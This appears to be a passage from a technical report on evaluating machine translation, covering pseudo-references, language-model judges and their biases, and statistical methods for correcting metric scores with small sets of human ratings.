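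COMET-22 had this advantage even though, as WMT had announced, the references were all machine translations that had been corrected or automatically selected. For a metric of this type, an imperfect reference seems to be much better than none. But the two best judges in the table had no reference, so some methods can score accurately without one.

### Building a reference from machine translations

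A pseudo-reference is a machine translation that researchers use as if it were a trusted human one. Kanojia and colleagues built pseudo-references for 16 of WMT's 2026 language pairs, ten of which had no human reference of any kind. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with up to five prompts each. The simplest prompt was WMT's own instruction. Others also asked for an analysis of the source, gave five example translations, or described the video or image that came with the text. This produced about 80,000 candidates.
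2. MetricX-24, CometKiwi and xCOMET scored every candidate without a reference.
3. A program discarded candidates with broken formatting and picked one of the rest for each document. In the first version, it picked the candidate with the best average rank on MetricX and CometKiwi.
4. GPT-5.5 corrected the chosen translation, in some versions for every document and in the final version only where the choice looked weak.

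The researchers then checked the first version's choices with a program that identifies languages. It flagged 154 of the 3,277 as being in the wrong language. In nine of these, the program had mistaken Indonesian for Malay, which left 145 genuine errors. Most were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the text should have been in Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. The table shows how many documents the program flagged under this method and three alternatives.

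| Translation into | Best average rank | Agreement among candidates | GPT-5.5 corrects everything | Language penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 63 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Kazakh | 54 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Armenian | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Indonesian (false alarms) | 9 | 13 | 18 | 0 |
| Other languages | 14 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 154 | 87 | 19 | 0 |

This probably happens because these metrics' input doesn't specify the target language. The multilingual models inside them give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages, which lets a metric compare a translation with its source. A good Russian translation can therefore match an English source as well as a good Kazakh one does, and the underlying models have trained on far more Russian than Kazakh. Similarly, MetricX-24 failed to penalise translations of Classical Chinese that were in modern Chinese instead of English.

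One method used COMET to pick, from the three top-ranked candidates, the one most similar to the other two. It removed fewer than half of the flagged documents. If several candidates are in Russian, the method can pick one of them because they resemble each other. Having GPT-5.5 correct every document fixed nearly all the genuine cases, but it rewrote more than 98 percent of the documents to repair a fault in fewer than 5 percent.

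Kanojia and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting a penalty from each candidate's score:

score = (μ − m)/σ − 3p

Here m is the candidate's MetricX score, where lower is better, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of MetricX over all candidates for the document. If the identification program recognises a language other than the target, p is its confidence, from 0 to 1. Otherwise p is 0.

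One document was a transcript of old film dialogue to be translated into Kazakh. Its candidates' MetricX scores had a mean of 8.42 and a standard deviation of 8.21. A candidate written in Russian, with a MetricX score of 1.65, was the best on all three metrics, so changing their weights couldn't have ruled it out. Without the penalty, it scores (8.42 − 1.65)/8.21 = 0.82, and the best Kazakh candidate, with a MetricX score of 2.58, scores 0.71. The program identified the first candidate as Russian with full confidence, so the penalty lowered its score to −2.18 and the Kazakh candidate won.

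Without the penalty, the same method would have chosen 162 documents that the program flags. The penalty made the average MetricX score only 0.05 points worse, which shows that the metric barely distinguished the right language from the wrong one. The program can also wrongly penalise correct translations, as it did with some Indonesian ones. It covers 97 languages, so researchers working with other languages would need a different tool.

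Other simple failures may need their own checks. Kanojia and colleagues cite 2022 work by Amrhein and Sennrich in which COMET, given enough candidates, selected untranslated copies of the source and translations with wrong numbers.

### How good the pseudo-references were

WMT's human raters later scored 2,292 of the documents as if they came from a participating system. The pseudo-references the program had kept from GPT-5.5 or Gemini scored within 2.1 points of each of the six strongest systems on the same passages, while those from the five other models scored 14.4 to 17.3 points below them. Kanojia and colleagues estimate that keeping only GPT-5.5 and Gemini translations would have raised the average from 75.9 to about 81.3. Choosing models that people generally rate highly would have worked better than using a metric to choose a translation for each document.

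The language penalty appears to have improved quality in two of the three languages with the most errors. The pseudo-references were 5.9 points behind the six strong systems on average, but only 1.2 points behind in Armenian and 3.1 in Kazakh. Removing the Russian candidates had left mostly translations by GPT-5.5 and Gemini. In Belarusian, the gap was 9.0 points, and even those two models' translations were well behind.

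chrF ranked the 30 systems about as well with pseudo-references as with human translations, although people rated the pseudo-references lower. On the 1,363 passages that also had a human translation written from scratch, people scored the human version 83.7 and the pseudo-reference 78.0. Kendall's tau was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human translations, a difference of about two of the 435 pairs of systems. Mistakes in a reference lower most systems' scores by similar amounts, so they may hardly affect the ranking. Kanojia and colleagues did not test whether this also holds for learned metrics.

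Resemblance between the references and one system's output is a more serious problem. GPT-5.5 produced 23 percent of the pseudo-references and had the highest chrF score against them, although people ranked it eighth. The obvious remedy is to leave out references written by any model under test, which is possible here because the researchers recorded the source of each reference.

Pseudo-references are probably least reliable on the most difficult unseen texts. All three models failed on the same two passages of *Drugs*. If researchers had used one of those translations as the reference, a system that made the same errors would have scored well. Choosing the reference from a larger set of translations doesn't help if they are all wrong.

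### Language-model judges

Language-model judges don't need a reference, and they have improved quickly relative to other metrics. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models ranked systems well but standard metrics with a reference did better on single segments. A year later, the best judges were well ahead on segments too, where Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 and COMET-22 scored 0.610.

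Better models are a likely reason for the reversal, but WMT also switched its references from new professional translations, used in 2025, to machine output, which may have handicapped COMET and chrF. The measures and languages changed too, so we can't tell how much of the reversal comes from better models.

Cohere's own tests also favour judges on single segments. In *North Small Translate*, the company compared metrics with internal human ratings of 24,000 translated segments in ten languages. A judge based on GPT-5.4 reached a pairwise accuracy of 51.0 percent, xCOMET 44.9 and spBLEU, a version of BLEU, 43.7. The measure gives credit for predicting ties, so 50 percent is not chance. Cohere says the result confirms the findings of Lavie and colleagues. It matches their findings for whole systems but contradicts those for segments, which are what Cohere measured.

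The choice of model seems to matter more than the details of the prompt. Tencent's TransRubric, which marks errors against a list of criteria, scored 0.744 on WMT's 2026 segments when it used Gemini 3.6 Flash. WMT's official entry with the same model scored 0.736 and was slightly better at ranking systems. Cohere gained only 0.4 percentage points by asking its judge to score fluency and accuracy separately. By contrast, the judge based on the older Llama 3.3 scored 0.510 on segments. It did worse than chrF both on segments and at ranking systems, although *Hy-MT3* concludes that every language-model judge clearly outperforms conventional metrics.

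A judge can also compare translations with each other instead of scoring each one alone. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that chose among its candidate translations by a round-robin vote. The vote agreed with human judgements much better than more standard selection methods based on quality metrics did.

Automatic judges give more consistent scores than people do, but this doesn't make them more accurate. Tencent had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English, and ran TransRubric on the same translations ten times. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points for the annotators and 3.3 for TransRubric. This compares ten different people with one system run ten times, and a biased judge can make the same mistake in every run.

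Accuracy is the more useful comparison. TransRubric agreed with experts on the better translation in 59.9 percent of pairs. The ten annotators averaged 54.7 percent, though three of them did better than TransRubric. The experts had started from the annotators' scores, which probably favoured the annotators. For Chinese and English, then, a judge can be about as useful as one professional rater, though neither is very reliable on a single pair.

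Researchers may not want to send private text to a company that runs a commercial judge. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which can run on a researcher's own computers, came close to the best available methods at ranking whole systems. The organisers of WMT's 2026 contest apparently reached a similar conclusion, since Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the subtitle of their findings as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

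### Judges in rare languages

Lavie and colleagues also reported that metrics and judges still did not perform consistently well across diverse languages. When Cohere used a judge's scores as the reward for training its translation model, some aspects of translation improved, but the output got worse in a few languages with little data. The company attributes this to the judge's weakness in those languages.

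The rankings in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* also suggest that a judge can fail in very small languages. FACET prompts GPT-4.1 mini to look for errors in three passes. One pass compares the translation with the source, another checks the fluency of each segment, and the third looks for inconsistent names and terms across the document. Each error gets a severity from 1 to 4, and the score is the negative of the sum of the severities.

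GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had an average rank of 18.4 over 21 language pairs. But FACET ranked it first for translation into Ladin, a language spoken in the Italian Alps, where the human translation came 15th. In Ligurian, another minority language of Italy, the human translation came 20th. GPT-4.1 mini probably knows too little Ladin and Ligurian to recognise good translations, though GPT OSS may be unusually good at Ladin or the human translations may have been poor.

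High average agreement in WMT's results may hide such failures. The 2026 averages cover eight language pairs, one of which involves a very small language, Northern Sámi, and its result would have little effect on the averages. Someone choosing a judge for a rare language needs the result for that language, or for one with similarly little text online.

### Preference for familiar wording

Kanojia and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge may score its own output higher than equally good output from other models. They cite 2024 work by Panickssery and colleagues, who studied summaries rather than translations.

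The scores in *Hy-MT3* allow a rough check for translation. Suppose judge A is based on model a, and judge B on model b. If each judge scores both models' translations, one can calculate

[A(a) − A(b)] − [B(a) − B(b)]

Self-preference can be estimated by comparing the gap that two judges find between the same two models. In Tencent's general translation tests, half of each TransRubric score came from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. TransRubric gave that model's translations an average of 94.1 and those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 92.1, a lead of 2.0 points for DeepSeek. A second judge, based on OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, gave them 82.7 and 83.0, a lead of 0.3 points for OpenAI. The two gaps therefore differ by 2.3 points in the direction of self-preference. If the judges use the same scale, any real difference in quality cancels out, and the 2.3 points show how much each judge favours its own developer's model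 relative to the other judge.

This is only suggestive, because the two judges had different prompts and may have used their scales differently or given weight to different qualities. A Qwen model produced the other half of the TransRubric score, yet Qwen's translations gained no similar advantage on TransRubric. Still, a shift of 2.3 points can matter at the top of the table, where the DeepSeek model came first on TransRubric by about 2 points but fourth under the other judge.

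FACET's rankings may also reflect a preference by GPT-4.1 mini for output from related models, but the evidence is inconclusive. FACET placed GPT-5.5 above Gemini 3.1 Pro, with average ranks of 4.6 and 10.5. The human ratings that Kanojia and colleagues analysed put Gemini ahead, by 80.8 to 78.2 on one large group of passages and 84.3 to 82.9 on the others. But FACET ranked both of OpenAI's GPT OSS models in the lower half, so GPT-4.1 mini doesn't favour everything from OpenAI. FACET also covered more language pairs than the human ratings did.

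A preference for familiar wording could also explain why FACET ranked corrected machine translations far above translations that people wrote from scratch. Their average ranks come from mostly different language pairs, but both kinds appear in Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese. In each pair, the corrected translation ranked first and the one written from scratch ranked 15th. The FACET paper suggests that corrected translations may be more polished, or that the judge may score translations that keep the structure of the source more leniently and penalise freer ones.

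Human raters put the translations from scratch first, which is evidence that FACET's ranking did not simply reflect quality. Their ratings don't show whether FACET gives higher scores to literal translation or to machine wording, because corrected machine output usually has both. Researchers could separate the two by asking translators to write a deliberately literal version without seeing any machine output. If FACET also ranked that version highly, literalness would be the better explanation. This matters for unseen literary or ancient texts, where a good translator may have to depart a long way from the source.

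### When the judge has trained on a translation

Remembering a published translation of the test passage could make a judge more accurate, for example by helping it interpret an obscure word. It could also introduce the faults of scoring against a single reference. A judge that had memorised Johnston's translation of Galen might mark "mixture" as an error because Johnston writes "temperament".

The risk is greatest when the translation system and the judge have both trained on the same published translation. The system can then repeat the published wording and the judge can recognise it, so the score rises without showing how well either would do on a new text.

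WMT's 2026 contest largely avoided this problem. The references were made for the contest, and participants had to submit their scores by 2 August, while WMT (2026) expected the human ratings to be complete only around September. The official entries therefore could not have learned from those ratings. Tencent tested TransRubric after the results were out, so its segment-level lead of 0.008 over the official Gemini entry is weaker evidence than that entry's own score.

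Researchers could use the Galen translations to test whether memorised text affects a judge's scores. For *On Mixtures*, they would find pairs of translations of the same passage that the specialists rated equally, where one is closer in wording to a published English version. They would ask a judge which is better, without giving it a reference, and count how often it chose the closer one. They would then do the same for *Drugs*, using Marai's new translation as the comparison. If the judge preferred the closer wording in *On Mixtures* but not in *Drugs*, that would suggest it had memorised the published versions, although differences in the translators' styles could also contribute. The judge would have to be a model trained before Marai's translation became available, since a newer one might have memorised that too.

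## Checking a metric with a few human ratings

Researchers with a hundred human ratings of an unseen corpus can use them to estimate how closely a metric's scores match human judgments, or to correct the metric's average score. A small sample is usually better used for correction, which gives a sound estimate of average translation quality even if the metric is poor.

### Correcting the metric's average

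In prediction-powered evaluation, the metric scores every passage and people rate a random sample. Researchers then adjust the metric's average by the mean difference between the human and metric scores on that sample.

Suppose a corpus has 1,100 passages and people rate 100 of them. On those 100, the human average is 71 and the metric's average is 82, so the metric scores them 11 points too high on average. On the other 1,000 passages the metric averages 80, so the corrected estimate of the human average is 80 − 11 = 69. This is lower than the raters' average of 71 because the metric's average is 2 points lower on these passages, a sign that the sample was slightly easier than the rest.

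With H for an average human rating and M for an average metric score, the general formula is

estimate = H_rated + λ × (M_unrated − M_rated)

The number λ sets how much the metric counts. Setting it to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 ignores the metric. Since the rated passages are a random sample, the difference in brackets is zero on average over repeated samples. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the metric is too generous, uses a different scale or gives lower scores to better translations. In practice, researchers have to estimate the best λ from the same ratings, which adds a small bias. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) show in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* that this bias shrinks faster than the random error as the sample grows.

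### How much a metric adds

If human ratings have standard deviation σ, the average of n ratings has variance σ²/n. With the best λ and many unrated passages, the corrected estimate has variance

σ²(1 − ρ²)/n

where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the ratings on single passages. The n ratings are then as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) ratings without a metric. With only N unrated passages, ρ² is multiplied by N/(N + n), which reduces the gain. The table shows how many ratings 100 are worth. Its last column assumes that metric scores and human ratings have the same spread.

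| Correlation ρ | Best λ, many unrated passages | Best λ, 400 unrated passages | λ = 1, many unrated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 360 | 237 | 333 |
| 0.62 | 162 | 144 | 132 |
| 0.10 | 101 | 101 | 56 |

The first two correlations are for BERTScore and COMET on Galen's *Drugs*. To use either metric on hundreds of unrated passages, someone would first have to write a reference translation for each one. Nobody has published correlations for reference-free metrics or judges on the Galen passages.

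The last column shows that with λ fixed at 1, a metric nearly unrelated to quality adds noise, making 100 ratings only as precise as 56 without the metric. *PPI++* (2023), a statistics paper, introduced λ to prevent this and describes the tuned estimate as never worse than using the ratings alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) disputes that this always holds, since λ itself has to be estimated. If the scores follow a normal distribution and there are many unrated passages, estimating λ from n ratings multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − 3). The metric then helps only if ρ² is greater than 1/(n − 2), which means a correlation above 0.24 with 20 ratings and above 0.10 with 100. In the bottom row of the table, the variance added by estimating λ cancels the gain of one rating. A useless metric can therefore do more harm with 20 ratings than with 100, where the effect is small.

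Noise in the ratings also limits the saving, because no metric can predict a rater's random errors. If those errors are independent, the largest share of ratings a metric can save equals the correlation between two raters' scores. At a correlation of 0.5, even a perfect metric can only halve the number of ratings needed. Chaganty and colleagues saved only 7 to 13 percent of the cost when they used the method on summaries and answers to questions. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric could guarantee a lower variance, so larger savings would need better metrics or less noisy ratings.

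### Ranking metrics by the ratings they save

To compare two translation systems, researchers apply the same formula to the difference between the systems' scores on each passage. The share of ratings saved is about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the differences in human ratings and the differences in metric scores. Gao and colleagues average this share over all pairs of systems and rank metrics by the result.

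The experiments used six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems, 25 to 35 metrics and 1,098 to 1,955 human-rated passages. Repeated trials used the ratings for 20 to 200 passages, with those for another 800 hidden, and compared the estimates with the human averages for the full dataset. Intervals based only on the language-model judge GEMBA were very narrow, but contained the correct difference about 30 percent of the time instead of the intended 95. After correction, the intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

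The best metrics saved a modest share of the human ratings, from 9.3 percent (Chinese–English, 2022) to 18.6 percent (English–Chinese, 2023). In the earlier example, 625 rated passages gave a standard error of one point. These metrics would reduce that number to between 509 and 567.

Metrics save fewer human ratings when comparing two systems than when scoring one, because they predict differences between human scores less well than the scores themselves. Across all metrics, the average correlation was 0.17 to 0.25 with the human differences and 0.27 to 0.43 with the human scores. Part of a metric's correlation with human scores comes from giving hard passages lower scores, which doesn't help when both systems translate the same passage. It is still better for people to rate both systems on the same passages, because using different passages for each system increased the variance of the corrected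 estimate by 11 to 167 percent on average, depending on the dataset.

The ranking by ratings saved looks very different from the usual rankings of metrics by how well they order whole systems. These are some of the 25 metrics for Czech–Ukrainian in 2024:

| Metric | Ratings saved | Rank by ratings saved | Rank by soft pairwise accuracy | Rank by correlation of system averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
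| MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| COMET-22 | 11.2% | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| BLEURT-20 | 11.1% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| chrF | 7.9% | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| spBLEU | 5.5% | 17 | 5 | 7 |
| CometKiwi | 2.5% | 22 | 23 | 23 |

MetricX-24 ranks only 11th by soft pairwise accuracy, which penalises a metric for favouring some systems on average. The correction removes that bias, so the metric's usefulness then depends on how well its scores show which passages one system translated better than the other. MetricX-24 also ranks first by Pairwise Difference Pearson, the segment-level measure that WMT now uses. Segment-level results are therefore more relevant than system-level results when choosing a metric to correct, while the reverse is true for a metric that will be used without any human ratings.

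CometKiwi, which needs no reference translation, saved only 2.5 percent here but was the best metric for English–Chinese, at 18.6 percent. A reference-free metric can therefore be as useful as any other, but its usefulness for one language pair is a poor predictor of its usefulness for another.

Standard significance tests can also produce too many false positives when the sample is very small. With 20 ratings, one such test on the corrected estimate found a difference between two equally good simulated systems in up to 12.3 percent of trials, instead of the intended 5 percent. Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test for such samples. It randomly reverses the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one. Its false positive rate stayed near 5 percent, although it assumes the differences are distributed symmetrically.

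### How little a small validation study proves

Many researchers use their ratings only to calculate a correlation and then decide whether to trust the metric. Suppose that the correlation is 0.5 on 30 translations. To find its uncertainty, Fisher's transformation converts r into a quantity z whose error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

Here z is 0.549 and its standard error is 1/√27, or 0.192. The 95 percent interval for z runs from 0.172 to 0.927, which converts back to correlations from 0.17 to 0.73. If scores follow a normal distribution, the study's result is consistent with both a nearly useless metric that orders 55 percent of pairs correctly (a correlation of 0.17) and a good one that orders 76 percent correctly (a correlation of 0.73).

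Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 on either side takes roughly 216 translations. Even that number assumes the translations are independent, and three systems' translations of the same ten passages are not. A low correlation may also result from a narrow range of translation quality rather than larger errors in the metric.

Thirty human ratings are more informative about a system's average quality than about how well the metric correlates with human judgment. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average has a standard error of 2.7 points, even without the metric. That is precise enough to show that a system the metric scores at 85 would get about 60 from human raters.

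### Ratings from the new corpus

The correction assumes the metric makes the same kinds of errors on the rated and unrated passages. This is reasonable if the rated passages are a random sample of the new corpus, but not if the ratings are left over from a WMT news test.

The Galen scores show how large the mistake can be. On *On Mixtures*, COMET averaged 80.1, which was 15.1 points below the specialists' average of 95.2. Adding 15.1 to COMET's average of 76.3 for *Drugs* gives 91.4, but the specialists' average was 79.9. The correction was therefore wrong by 11.5 points, even though both texts had the same author and were translated by the same systems. Part of this error may come from the two texts' different numbers of references, which can also vary between corpora.

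Each translation system also needs its own ratings, since a metric may overrate one system more than another, as Schmidt and colleagues found with X-ALMA. A random number generator should choose the passages. If raters start at the beginning of a book or pick the pages they find easiest, the sample may differ from the rest, and the formula's result will not show this.

### Rare failures

A random sample can estimate the average well and still miss the worst translations. If one passage in 100 is disastrous, a random sample of 100 has about a 37 percent chance of including no disastrous passages (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A 95 percent chance of including at least one requires about 300 ratings. These failures also have little effect on the average, which falls by only 0.8 points if one passage in 100 loses 80 points.

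When failures are more common, missing them can distort the average too. Someone who rated three of the ten *Drugs* passages at random would miss both disastrous ones 47 percent of the time. The other eight average 91.4, compared with 79.9 for all ten. The scores in such a sample would also be close together, so the calculated standard error would be far too small.

Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, give an error bound that makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed:

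s × √(2 ln(3/δ)/n) + 3R ln(3/δ)/n

In this formula, s is the standard deviation in the sample, R is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in the whole test set, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For 100 ratings with a standard deviation of 5, on a test set where scores could range from 0 to 100, the usual 95 percent interval is about 1 point on either side of the average. The formula's bound is 13.7 points, of which 12.3 come from the term containing R. Most of the usual interval's apparent precision therefore depends on assuming there are no extreme scores outside the sample.

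Researchers can reduce the risk by dividing the corpus into groups and rating a larger share of the passages that look risky, such as those with many rare words. They must then weight each group's average by the group's size. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 passages look risky, and people rate all 50 and a random 50 of the others. If the first group averages 40 and the second 92, the estimate for the corpus is 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 92 = 89.4. The unweighted average of the 100 ratings would be 66.

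Concentrating human ratings on suspicious passages helps only if the warning sign is a good one. Saldías and colleagues simulated different ways of choosing passages, using MQM ratings from WMT's 2020 news test. For English–German, the average error was 0.171 MQM points with random sampling and 0.213 when they concentrated the ratings on documents where metrics predicted the most variable quality. Spreading the ratings over documents in proportion to their length reduced the error to 0.158, and adding a correction based on metric scores reduced it to 0.147. For Chinese–English, the combined method lowered the error from 0.290 to 0.224. These are averages over many samples, and on any single sample the better method was only slightly more likely to give the smaller error. A cautious plan would therefore keep a good share of the ratings for passages that raise no suspicion.

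### Accuracy or fluency

Which metric passes a check also depends on what the raters count as an error. They can judge a translation's adequacy (how accurately it conveys the meaning) or its fluency (how well it reads), and a translation can be good on one but poor on the other. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, calculated separate MQM scores for adequacy and fluency in five WMT datasets from 2023 and 2024. The two scores favored different systems in 26 to 33 percent of pairs.

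MQM adds accuracy and fluency errors into one total, so the ranking of systems mostly follows whichever kind varies more between them. In these datasets accuracy varied more, with an average variance of 0.36 compared with 0.12 for fluency. The total agreed with the accuracy ranking on 96 percent of system pairs and with the fluency ranking on 76 percent. WMT's tests therefore favour metrics that detect accuracy errors well. Shayegh and colleagues attribute this partly to MQM's penalties and partly to which systems took part.

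To remove the second cause, they built artificial systems from the real translations. The first contained the most accurate translation of every passage, the second contained the next most accurate, and so on. They built another set the same way, ranking by fluency, and tested 13 metrics on both sets together. By pairwise accuracy, the largest version of CometKiwi fell from first place to seventh, and a version of MetricX that the researchers had trained rose from seventh to third. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which develops MetricX.

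*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), which shares its first author with the earlier paper, rejects the idea that this removes a bias. Real systems may well differ more in accuracy than in fluency, and nobody knows the true mix, so an equal balance is not necessarily the correct one. The paper also argues that the artificial systems are unrealistic, because each one's quality varies too little from passage to passage. It keeps the real systems and gives some of them more weight than others to reach a chosen balance

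β = accuracy variance / (accuracy variance + fluency variance)

A β near 1 means that the systems differ almost entirely in accuracy. When the researchers varied β for Chinese–English in 2023, versions of MetricX and xCOMET repeatedly swapped places in the ranking. For English–German in 2024, their order stayed largely the same. The researchers picked these two datasets to illustrate both outcomes, so the results don't show how often the balance between accuracy and fluency matters. The rankings also changed when the researchers removed systems at random, but that balance was not the main reason.

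The later paper's position is more convincing for anyone testing a metric on a new corpus, because the right balance between accuracy and fluency depends on what the translation is for. A historian reading Galen may accept awkward English if every drug name is right, but a publisher of novels can't. The paper suggests writing a few pairs of translations in which one is slightly more accurate and the other slightly more fluent, choosing the better one in each pair, and adjusting β until the test favours metrics that score the chosen translations higher.

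The instructions to raters also affect what a small local check can show. The specialists who rated the Galen translations ignored clumsy English, so their scores can't show whether a metric detects it. What raters are asked to judge also affects how many ratings a metric saves. If a metric has a correlation of 0.6 with ratings of accuracy and 0.2 with ratings of fluency, 100 ratings combined with the metric estimate accuracy as precisely as 156 ratings alone, but estimate fluency only as precisely as 104.
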